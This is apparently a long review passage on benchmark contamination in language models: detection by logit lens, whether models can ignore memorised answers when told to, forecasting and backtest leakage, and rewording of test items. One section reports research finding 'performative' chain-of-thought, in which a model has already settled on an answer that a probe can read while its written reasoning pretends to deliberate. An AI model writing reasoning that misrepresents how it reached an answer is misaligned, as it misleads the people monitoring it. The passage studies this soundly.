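With an open model, researchers can also examine the calculations that lead to an answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates an internal state, and it normally predicts the next token from the last layer's state alone. A technique called the logit lens treats an earlier layer's state as if it were the last, which gives a rough picture of what the model would predict if it stopped there.

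He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LogitTrace*, use this technique to look for answers that form unusually early. They give the model a mathematics problem, ask for the answer immediately, and record the probability *p*_ℓ(*d*) of each digit *d* at each layer ℓ, counting digits only. They also calculate the entropy,

*H*_ℓ = −Σ_d *p*_ℓ(*d*) log *p*_ℓ(*d*),

which is about 2.3 when all ten digits are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain of one. A small classifier receives these values, the highest digit probability, and the changes in all of them from layer to layer. It learns to tell problems the model has seen from problems it has not. On seen problems, the model tends to settle on a digit in earlier layers.

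LogitTrace detects contamination in reworded problems better than completion tests do. On reworded problems given to Qwen-2.5-7B, it flagged 63% of those labelled contaminated and 2% of those labelled clean, while a completion test flagged 17% and 4%. LogitTrace did worse on problems translated into French, flagging only 20% of the contaminated ones.

The labels are the weak point because the contaminated and clean problems come from different collections. He and colleagues call a problem contaminated if the model can complete its text exactly, and they take these problems from MATH-500 and from AIME papers up to 2024. The classifier could have learned to distinguish the collections, or easy problems from hard ones, instead of contamination. The researchers describe the clean collections as newer than the models, but one, Minerva Math, dates from 2022.

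In a second experiment, He and colleagues controlled the exposure by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a set of problems 32 times. The share of problems that the unchanged classifier flagged rose from 2% to between 15% and 45%, and was higher when fine-tuning could adjust more parameters. This is better evidence that exposure changes how the answer forms, although the classifier still missed more than half the problems. The researchers also did not compare the results with those for similar problems left out of the fine-tuning, so some of the change may come from training on mathematics in general.

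He and colleagues also describe a model that produced a full solution from a few keywords. The original question asks for the smallest rotation that maps a regular pentagon onto itself. They reduced it to "minimum rotation degrees, regular pentagon, symmetry", and the model still answered 72° and explained why. They think the model was probably recalling the solution rather than reasoning.

However, the keywords contain everything the question does, so anyone who knows some geometry could guess the question and divide 360 by 5. The model also correctly answered 60° for a hexagon, and for an impossible polygon with 4.5 sides it divided 360 by 4.5 and got 80°, an answer it is unlikely to have memorised. More tellingly, the model stated its answer before explaining it every time, so the written explanation can't have produced the answer, whether or not the model had seen the question.

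Reasoning models write their explanation before the answer, but they may have settled on the answer before they begin. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice from part of its chain of thought. The first uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the internal values it computes as it processes text). The second cuts the reasoning short and makes the model choose an option. The third uses a monitor, another language model that reads the text so far and reports whether the reasoning model has committed to an answer.

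The experiments used two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU and mostly requires recalling facts. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could predict the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved at more similar rates.

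Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. A value near 0 means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the probe could detect it.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In one example, a history question asks what the term "New World Order" means. The probe was over 90% confident in DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer before the reasoning began, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%.

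Some of the reasoning was genuine. On one question about Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer that is right for Python 2. Its text then corrected this to the answer for Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were also about twice as common per step in responses where the probe was less confident. A change of mind in the text therefore usually reflects real uncertainty somewhere in the response, though not always at that exact point.

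Boppana and colleagues found that written reasoning can conceal an answer the model has already reached, but they did not measure exposure to test items, so their results don't show where the answer came from. DeepSeek-R1 may have learned what "New World Order" means from history books, without having seen the MMLU question. A model that had never seen any of the questions might still know many of the facts and write performative reasoning about them.

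### Memory or silent calculation

An early answer could also come from calculation that the model doesn't write down. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tried to distinguish such calculation from memory. They tested three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 250 GSM8K problems in eleven languages. They cut each chain of thought at various points and made the model answer from what remained. With no written reasoning, the largest model got about a fifth of the problems right on its first attempt in English and several other widely used languages.

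The researchers also had to allow for chains of thought that state the answer early. Let *a*(*r*) be the model's accuracy when it can see a fraction *r* of its reasoning, and let *g*(*r*) be the share of those correct answers that the visible text already contains. Their score for unwritten reasoning is

LRS = ∫₀¹ *a*(*r*)(1 − *g*(*r*)) d*r*.

The score would be 1 for a model that always had the right answer from the start and never wrote it in its reasoning. The largest model, tested in English, scored 0.53 on GSM8K problems and 0.06 on AIME problems. These models could rarely answer a competition problem before they had written most of the solution.

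To test for memory, Liu and colleagues took the GSM8K problems that a model could solve without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They changed one number in each problem so that the answer should change, then checked whether the model still gave the old answer. In English, the three models gave the old answer on 27–32% of the problems when they had to answer immediately, and on 16–25% when they could reason first. The true rate of recall is probably lower, because a problem counted if any of ten attempts gave the old answer, and about a tenth of the edited problems still had the same answer by mistake.

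A model can also give the original answer through an ordinary error. In the variant of the robe question with 6 bolts of blue fibre, the correct answer is 9. A model that works out the white fibre as half of 6 but forgets to add the blue will answer 3, the original answer, without recalling it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalculated their answers. This goes further than the evidence, because the study doesn't report how often the models gave the correct new answer. A model that avoids the old answer may have calculated the new one without writing out its reasoning, or it may have guessed. Their paraphrasing test supports them somewhat better. The largest model still solved 81% of the reworded English problems without writing any reasoning, so it was not relying on the exact wording. But Lan and colleagues found that models often still give memorised answers after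 a problem is reworded.

The best evidence that models can calculate without writing out their steps comes from the matched variants in the Zero-CoT Probe. GPT-5.1 gave correct immediate answers to 54% of the GSM8K variants and 38% of the MATH-500 variants. It could not have memorised those answers, because the researchers made the questions themselves and kept them private. A correct immediate answer to a school arithmetic question is therefore weak evidence of exposure. A correct immediate answer to an AIME problem is stronger evidence, at least for models like those Liu and colleagues tested, but a more capable model may be able to solve harder problems without writing anything down.

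A model may have to write one thing to be honest about its reasoning and another to reason as if it had not seen the answer. Suppose the unexposed model silently works out the robe question at once, then writes an explanation to go with its answer. If the exposed model remembers the answer and writes the same explanation, its reasoning is answer-blind by definition, because its output matches the unexposed model's, but neither explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation from the exposed model would say that it remembered the answer, which the unexposed model would never write.

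Gaps in the logic are also an unreliable sign that a model has memorised the answer. Models writing proofs sometimes take illogical shortcuts, such as checking a few cases and then treating the general claim as proved, even on competition problems too new for them to have memorised. An auditor who counts such shortcuts on a suspect test needs to know how often the same model takes them on new problems of similar difficulty.

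Claude's AIME solution is harder to explain as a shortcut. A shortcut usually skips a step but still reaches the conclusion that the earlier steps were leading to. Claude's last line contradicts the line before it and still gives the right answer, and Anthropic found AIME solutions in the training data, so memorization is a much more likely explanation.

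## Can a model ignore a known answer when told to?

The simplest way to try to stop a model from using an answer it knows is to tell it to respond as if it did not know the answer. Researchers call this simulated ignorance. True ignorance means that the model's training data never contained the answer. The instruction often changes what a model writes, but the result seldom matches what a truly ignorant model would write. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting, where researchers want to test models on past events instead of waiting months for new ones.

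People also find it hard to ignore an answer they know. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the events had turned out. Those who knew the outcome judged it to have been more likely than those who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites later experiments in which this effect, called hindsight bias, persisted even when people were told to overcome it or had an incentive to pretend they didn't know the outcome.

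### When the answer is in the prompt

Tests of hindsight bias in language models usually put the outcome in the prompt, so that researchers can compare the same model's answers with and without it. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave 20 models pairs of management decisions that differed in the part meant to trigger a bias. Every model showed hindsight bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, scores ranged from 0.12 for a very small Llama model to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, with an average of 0.33. Random answers scored 0.01.

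Newer models do better when they have an instruction to set the outcome aside. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. A model first estimated the probability of an outcome *O*ₖ without knowing what happened, which gives *F*(*O*ₖ). In a separate conversation it learned that *O*ₖ had happened, and had to ignore this and estimate the probability from the situation alone, which gives *H*(*O*ₖ). The average shift is

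*b* = ½ Σₖ [*H*(*O*ₖ) − *F*(*O*ₖ)].

Hindsight bias would make *b* positive, but it was slightly negative for GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Allowing for chance, the average *b* was at least 1.2 percentage points below zero for GPT-6.1 Sol and at least 1.8 below for Sonnet 5.5. These models may be overcorrecting a little, although Jhang points out that the wording of the second question or noise in the first estimates could also make *b* negative. The instruction to ignore the outcome did have an effect, since Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher without it.

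An instruction can also move a model's answers further from those it would give without the information. Christian and Mazor tested this with yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They removed race and gender to find each model's blind decision, then put those details back and added various instructions. They measured each decision by the log-odds of "yes" against "no". The table shows the average distance from the blind decision, in logits.

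| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, given in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 3.85 logits between the individual decisions and the blind ones is enough to turn a 50% probability of "yes" into 98%, and every instruction increased that distance. Yet the instructions mostly reduced the average bias for or against particular groups, and with the redacted version neither race nor gender had a significant effect on average. A researcher who looked only at group averages would have wrongly concluded that redaction worked.

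Letting the model send the redacted scenario to a fresh copy of itself, which had never seen the details, did work. That doesn't work for an answer learned in training, because every copy of the model has the same parameters.

Instructions to keep a secret also have a limited effect. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote texts after learning a secret word. Without instructions to hide it, four models gave the word away in their writing in 97–100% of tests. Telling them not to reveal it lowered the rate by 20–27 percentage points. The instruction made no difference for Claude Opus, which gave the word away in 78% of tests without it.

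### Forecasting events that have already happened

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models can ignore knowledge from training when told to. The researchers asked nine models to forecast events from 2023 to 2025 using only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, then checked whether the models did better on events whose outcomes they could have learned in training.

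They scored each forecast with the Brier score. If a model gives an event the probability *p*, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

*B* = (*p* − *y*)².

Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a probability of 0.45 to a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025. The ceasefire happened, so the score was (0.45 − 1)², or about 0.30. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. The same model gave a probability of 0.04 to a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by 1 January 2024, which didn't happen, so it scored 0.0016.

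The yes-or-no questions came from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The paper gives the total as 477 in one place and 470 in another, but its two groups add up to 477. The 201 earlier questions resolved before April 2024, the earliest knowledge cutoff among the nine models, so every model could have learned the outcomes. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, January 2025. Li and colleagues inferred exposure from these dates and did not check the training data.

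They class three of the models as reasoning models: GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The other six are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Each model answered under four conditions, in a two-by-two design:

| | No cutoff instruction | Told to use only knowledge from before 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | Baseline | Instruction alone |
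| Reason in writing first | Reasoning alone | Instruction and reasoning |

Under the instruction, the earlier questions test simulated ignorance and the later ones test true ignorance. The measure of failure is the gap between them,

Δ = average *B* on later questions − average *B* on earlier questions.

If the instruction worked, Li and colleagues argue, the models would do equally well on both groups and Δ would be close to 0.

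The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall. In business it closed 91%, leaving a difference of 0.010 in the Brier score, but in politics and geopolitics it closed 33%, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that a model learns heavily reported events, such as elections, more deeply, which makes them harder to suppress.

Having the models reason first did not help much. Without the cutoff instruction, it made their forecasts worse on the earlier questions and better on the later ones, perhaps because it interrupted direct recall of the outcome. With the instruction, it slightly widened the gap, from 0.064 to 0.067 for the six ordinary models and from 0.086 to 0.097 for the three reasoning models.

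The written reasoning gave little sign of the problem. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check it for contradictions and references to later events, and its judgments matched human judgments 94% of the time on a sample of 36 texts. Under the instruction, 98.8% of the reasoning models' texts and 98.2% of the other models' texts mentioned no later events, and 99.4% and 96.7%, respectively, had no logical errors. The reasoning models' forecasts still benefited more from the earlier dates.

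The comparison between the two kinds of model is less reliable than the overall result. It compares three models with six that differ in size and knowledge as well as training, and the difference in references to later events is tiny. The gpt-oss models also reason at length before they answer, so counting them as ordinary models blurs the distinction between the two groups.

An auditor can catch some leaks by reading the model's explanation. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote that the parliaments of Turkey and Hungary had ratified the application, which they did in March 2023, and gave a probability of 1. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that splits a written explanation into single claims, finds the earliest date on which each could have been known, and estimates how much each contributed to the forecast. But this method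 can't catch knowledge that affects the probability without appearing in the text. In the case of Russia and Ukraine, Gemini-2.5-Pro argued that lasting ceasefires within a year are rare, which it could have written whether or not it knew the war had continued.

### Were the later questions harder?

The result depends on the two groups of questions being equally difficult. If events in 2025 were harder to predict, the models would have done worse on them even without any leak.

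Li and colleagues compared the two groups of questions using human forecasts from the first two weeks after each question opened. Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so people found them about equally hard. Li and colleagues compare this difference of 0.011 with one of 0.13 for the models, which they describe as the gap between simulated and true ignorance. But 0.13 is about twice the gap they report elsewhere for models told to ignore what they know. It more likely comes from models that weren't given that instruction, since closing 48% of 0.13 would leave about 0.07.

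The human scores also don't fully answer the objection. Metaculus users could read the news on the day they made their forecasts, while the models had to reason from what was known at the end of 2022. Even a model that followed this instruction perfectly would be forecasting one year ahead on some questions and more than two years ahead on others, and would probably do worse on the more distant ones. That could produce a gap, so some of the remaining 52% may be due to how far ahead the models had to forecast.

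Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. Events in the last quarter of 2024 came before DeepSeek-V3.2's knowledge cutoff but after GPT-5.1's, which was September 2024. On questions about these events, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), as we would expect if DeepSeek had learned the outcomes.

DeepSeek's advantage does not seem to come from being a better forecaster. On later events, which neither model could have learned, it scored 0.23, which is 0.02 worse than GPT-5.1's 0.21. It was 0.068 better than GPT-5.1 when the questions fell before DeepSeek's own cutoff. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. These patterns are hard to explain by question difficulty alone.

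The cutoff dates are too uncertain to support the argument fully. The paper gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a study of AI agents in finance, notes that a model's knowledge can effectively end months before the date its developer reports. If that is true of DeepSeek, the model would have learned few outcomes from late 2024, and something else would have to explain its advantage. By the stated rule, questions from late 2024 should also have belonged to neither group. Yet the paper uses the November 2024 ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon as an example of true ignorance in Gemini-2.5-Pro, whose cutoff is January 2025.

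Leakage therefore very probably explains much of the gap, but the 52% figure is not a precise measure of it. A cleaner test would compare versions of one model trained on data up to different dates.

### Facts that bear on a question indirectly

Telling a model to ignore what it knows may work for some facts but not others. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) separates facts that a question asks for directly from facts that only affect the right answer. The study used prompts to set an artificial knowledge cutoff for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, then tested them with three kinds of question.

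Some questions were about facts that had changed, such as who is president of the United States. With a cutoff in 2022, the model should answer Joe Biden. Others were about the meaning of a word, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010, when it meant the sound of a clock. The third kind was about something that a later event had altered. With a cutoff in 2018, the model should answer that the Tokyo Olympics are in 2020, the planned year, because the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021 came after the cutoff.

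The prompts succeeded on 82.5% of the changed facts and 70.0% of the word meanings, but on only 19.2% of the questions with an indirect link. Withholding a fact seems easier for a model than undoing its consequences. The question about the Olympics doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to recognize that the pandemic matters and came after the cutoff, then work out what would have happened without it.

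Reasoning models did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% of them and o3 on 48–53%, depending on the prompt, compared with 14–20% for GPT-4o. This doesn't necessarily contradict the apparently opposite finding by Li and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, a question about a changed fact or an indirect effect has two options, and the prompt succeeds if the model switches to the other one. A model can do that by working out which answer is expected. It can also recall that the organisers had planned the Games for 2020, a year that is still in their official name. Li and colleagues measured whether forecasts were better than they should have been, and a model that is good at answering as if it were an earlier date may still fail that test.

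Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*) tried to improve the prompts by having the model write a short reminder before answering. In Self-Recall, it states its artificial cutoff in one sentence. In Question-Recall, it recalls relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their dates. It doesn't list the facts it has to leave out, since listing them might make it more likely to use them.

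The table shows how often the model gave the right answer for the cutoff. The first three columns cover questions with an indirect link, and the last covers a new test of historical events.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.3-70B, historical events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 50.5% | 39.0% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 25.1% | 32.6% | 61.2% | 82.2% |
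| With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 66.4% | 58.6% | 70.2% | 89.5% |

The reminders helped all three models on indirect questions, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate. Asai and colleagues suggest that this reasoning leads the model to retrieve relevant facts from after the cutoff. On changed facts, the two reminders raised GPT-4o's score from 64.7% to 74.3% but slightly lowered gpt-oss-120b's, from 80.7% to 78.8%.

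These rates are not comparable with those in the earlier study, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* With the same basic prompt and the original measure, which counts any change of answer, GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4% of indirect questions in that study and 56.7% in the later one. One reason for the difference may be that Asai and colleagues kept only the questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff.

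The historical test gives the model the name of one of 900 wars, battles and other events, along with a cutoff zero to nine years before it. The model must then answer whether such an event has ever occurred. The right answer is always "no", so a model that denied every event would score 100%. Adding events from before the cutoff, where the right answer is "yes", would show whether the reminders make the model better at telling earlier events from later ones or just more likely to answer "no".

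### Economic forecasts and financial backtests

Leakage has practical consequences in finance, where analysts use backtests to see how a forecasting method or trading strategy would have performed in the past. A backtest has look-ahead bias if it uses information from after the forecast date. With older statistical methods, analysts could prevent this by leaving out the later data, but a language model has already trained on those data.

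Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o to predict whether American economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. The instruction had no visible effect on accuracy, which was 97.6% for quarters before that date and 98.0% for those after it. About half of all quarters exceed 2.5%, so 98% is far more accurate than a real forecast could be expected to be. For quarters after the model's real cutoff, October 2023, accuracy was 40%, though that figure rests on only a handful of quarters.

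They also argue that a lower score would not have shown that the instruction worked. Let *θ* be the trained model's parameters and *θ*ₜ the parameters it would have had if training had stopped at time *t*. For a question *Q*, the analyst wants the answer *δ*(*Q*; *θ*ₜ) but observes *δ*(*Q*, *P*; *θ*), where *P* is the instruction. Changing *P* changes the answer but not *θ*. The forecast might be worse because the model has stopped using the outcome, or because it still uses the outcome to imitate a poor forecaster. The model with parameters *θ*ₜ corresponds to the unexposed model for a test item.

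In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Eliseev and Seleznev tested the instruction without that model. They asked a model to forecast one year ahead from a few economic statistics. One prompt dated the statistics to 15 May 2005 and told the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002. The other was identical except that it moved the statistics and the forecast to 2030. A model that ignored everything it knew from after the 2002 cutoff would have no reason to treat 2005 differently from 2030, so its forecasts for the two prompts should have the same distribution.

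They repeated this for interest rates, inflation and growth at 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed the test on all three variables. The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic in 2020.

The explanations often showed no obvious sign of hindsight. Given the figures for November 2008, DeepSeek-V3.1 argued that low interest rates and weak growth pointed to a recession, sometimes without mentioning any event from after the cutoff. That argument is less convincing because the model gave more weight to inflation when the same figures were dated 2030. Hindsight was more obvious in a related test, where a Qwen3 forecast dated August 2008 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

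Failing the test shows that the date affects the forecast, which could happen for reasons other than a leak. The model may have mistaken the forecast date for the cutoff, or it may treat some years differently for no good reason. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by comparing forecasts for various future dates, and the differences were usually much smaller. Most of the references they found to later events concerned the years between the cutoff and the forecast date. This is good evidence that the models did not follow the instruction, but weaker evidence that they used the outcome.

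Trading results are consistent with this. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) reports that backtest returns often collapse after the model's knowledge cutoff. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) notes that such a drop doesn't prove memorisation, because the market may also have changed.

Leakage can also change which model looks best. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, leaves out any question that opened before the tested model's cutoff, because models with recent cutoffs otherwise look stronger than they are. Even then, a model may find the outcome by searching the web. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that restricting a search to pages from before a certain date still lets in later information, such as updates to old articles.

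Hiding names and dates from a model is no more dependable than telling it to ignore what it knows. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed them from transcripts of companies' calls with investors, GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta or Microsoft. For Apple, it also named the right quarter and year 93.2% of the time.

### From past events to exam questions

Unlike a forecast, an exam question has an answer that a model can work out. Nobody at the end of 2022 could have been sure who would win the 2024 American election, so a model that is nearly certain of the winner must be using later knowledge. But a model that answers 3 to the robe question may have done the arithmetic. The unexposed model in the earlier example gives that answer with a probability of 0.60, so an exposed model that followed the instruction perfectly would still be right 60% of the time.

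It is harder to check whether a model has ignored a test question it has seen than whether it has ignored everything after a certain date. The instruction is probably also harder to follow. A date at least identifies which facts to set aside, and models often know when an event took place. To ignore having seen a math question, the model would have to set aside the stored answer but still use the arithmetic needed to work it out.

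A model can avoid relying on its memory of an exam answer by working through the problem again, but it can't work out the result of an election this way. Researchers can also measure the remaining effect of memory more easily with exams, because they can test the model on matched variants of the questions. They have no second 2024 election with a different winner to use for comparison.

The results on indirect questions suggest that knowing an answer could affect a model's confidence figures and difficulty ratings, even though requests for these don't ask for the answer. If exam questions behave like questions about the Tokyo Olympics, an exposed model may withhold the answer, 3, and still underestimate how hard the question is for ten-year-olds. This is a conjecture, since these studies of instructions used past events or information in the prompt.

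To test whether a model can ignore a known answer, researchers would need to give the same instruction to exposed and unexposed versions of the model, because being told to act ignorant may change the answers even of a version that never saw the test. Suppose the instruction lowers the unexposed version's probability of answering correctly from 0.60 to 0.40, and the exposed version's from 0.98 to 0.60. The exposed version would then match the unexposed version's original 0.60, but only because two errors cancel out. Memory would still be adding 0.20 to its probability of answering correctly, while the instruction would be subtracting 0.20 from the probability it could have reached by reasoning alone.

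## Do reworded questions or corrected outputs restore the answers of an unexposed model?

If a model can't reliably ignore an answer when told to, an evaluator can change what the model reads or adjust the probabilities it gives to its answers. Neither approach alters the model's parameters, so the memory remains. These changes often lower an inflated score, but the model's answers to individual questions often still differ from those of a model that never saw the test.

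### Rewording the question

In *Inference-Time Decontamination*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) automated the most obvious repair, rewording the test. A detector based on Min-K% flags items the model has probably seen, and GPT-4 rewrites them. In arithmetic problems, GPT-4 changes the setting but keeps the numbers and the calculation, so a problem about a robe might become one about a tailor's order. In knowledge questions, it substitutes synonyms but keeps names and figures. If the detector still flags the result, GPT-4 rewrites it again, up to three times in all.

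The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they had trained on half of each test. Rewriting lowered its accuracy on the GSM8K questions it had seen from 40.1% to 30.9%, which they describe as a return to normal. But the model scored only 18.6% on the unseen half, which had been just as hard for the original model, so rewriting removed less than half of the advantage. On a sample from MMLU, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 70.9%, compared with 53.6% on unseen questions. This was partly because the detector missed some seen questions, including more than a third of those from GSM8K. But even when the researchers rewrote every seen question, the model scored 28.8% on GSM8K and 61.3% on MMLU, still higher than on unseen questions.

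Much of what a model gains from seeing a question doesn't depend on the wording. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 100 GSM8K questions in their original wording and used 100 other questions to control for general effects of the training. Relative to the control questions, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on the original wording and 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. About three-quarters of the gain remained after rewording, though the 95% interval runs from 50% to 113%. For one model, StableLM-2, the gain was slightly larger on the paraphrases.

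These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and trained on the leaked questions three times in a short final stage, so the share could differ for leaks in ordinary training. Part of the measured gain also came from protection against forgetting. In one run, OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on the questions outside its training set, while its score on the leaked questions fell much less.

Rewording can also lower the score of a model that has no memory of the test. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, studied HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a passage. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of clean models by about 21 points, as much as for models deliberately trained on the test. An evaluator who attributed the whole drop to contamination would correct the clean models' scores for contamination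 that wasn't there. Rewording can also improve individual answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases in which a model failed the original question but answered a paraphrase correctly.

Rewording may matter less if the goal is only to rank models. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. This result alone is weak evidence, because the models could carry most of their advantage over to the paraphrases, but a ranking on newly written questions also had a correlation of 0.972 with the original ranking.

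### Shuffling the answer options

An evaluator can also reorder the options in a multiple-choice test. Suppose the robe question offers A) 2, B) 2.5, C) 3 and D) 4. If 3 moves to position A, a model that memorised "C" will get the question wrong, but one that memorised "3" can still get it right.

Models sometimes memorize the order of a question's answer options. A question with four options has 24 possible orders, and *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) gives an example in which Qwen2-7B assigned the published order a higher probability than any of the other 23. LLaMA2-7B showed no such preference for the same question.

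If a model has memorised the text of the right option, shuffling the options may not help. Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned StableLM-2 on questions from ARC, a school science test, each followed by the text of its answer. Accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions and by 51 points when the researchers reworded the questions but kept the options. Shuffling could not have reduced these gains, because the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each option and never showed it a list. When they also reworded the options, accuracy still rose by about 20 points, averaged over four training runs.

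Shuffling often has little effect on a model's overall score, though many individual answers can still change. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling changed the average accuracy of two models on six medical datasets by less than 1 percentage point.

### Comparing answers item by item

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, checked 20 ways of updating a test, including shuffling and the rewriting procedure from *Inference-Time Decontamination*. They used three detectors to choose ten models that showed no sign of exposure to the tests, then trained exposed versions of those models.

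Let *R*(*M*, *D*) be the list of right and wrong answers that an unexposed model *M* gives on a test *D*. Let *D*′ be the updated test and *M*′ the exposed model. If *H* is the share of items on which two lists differ, the two measures are

Fidelity = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*), *R*(*M*, *D*′)),

Resistance = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*′), *R*(*M*′, *D*′)).

Fidelity is high if the unexposed model gets the same items right before and after the test is updated. Resistance is high if the exposed and unexposed models get the same items right on the updated test. A good update needs both. Replacing an arithmetic test with history questions would give high resistance, but the new test would no longer measure arithmetic.

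On MMLU, shuffling had a fidelity of 0.81, so about 19% of the unexposed models' results changed between right and wrong. It raised resistance only from 0.88 to 0.89 under the milder of two levels of exposure. Rewriting did little better, with a fidelity of 0.84 and a resistance of 0.90. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning gave significantly higher resistance than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks.

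Some of these methods changed the meaning anyway. One rewrite of "At what age can you vote?" restricted the question to the United States, which made the original answer wrong. The other four methods generated new questions from the old ones. They raised resistance on MMLU to between 0.91 and 0.97, but fidelity fell to 0.70 or less.

Sun and colleagues at the University of Cambridge directly compared how much probability models give to each option, which lists of right and wrong answers can't show. They used the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and MMLU-Pro, as well as a Qwen model of the same size and a multiple-choice version of MATH. They trained the exposed and unexposed versions of each model on opposite halves of each test, along with about 110,000 unrelated examples.

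The first measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the unexposed model's probabilities *p*ᵢ and the repaired model's probabilities *p̂*ᵢ, averaged over the *N* leaked items:

*D*_KL = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σ_y *p*ᵢ(*y*) log(*p*ᵢ(*y*)/*p̂*ᵢ(*y*)).

It is 0 if the probabilities are identical, and it grows quickly when the repaired model almost rules out an answer that the unexposed model often gives. The second measure looks only at the right option *r*ᵢ:

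*D*_right = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |*p̂*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ) − *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ)|.

For the robe, suppose the unexposed model gives probabilities of 0.60 to 3, 0.25 to 2.5 and 0.15 to 4, while the exposed model gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The KL divergence is

0.60 log(0.60/0.98) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.01) + 0.15 log(0.15/0.01) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 + 0.41 = 0.92.

The two positive terms come from mistakes that the exposed model has almost stopped making. The probabilities on the right answer differ by 0.38.

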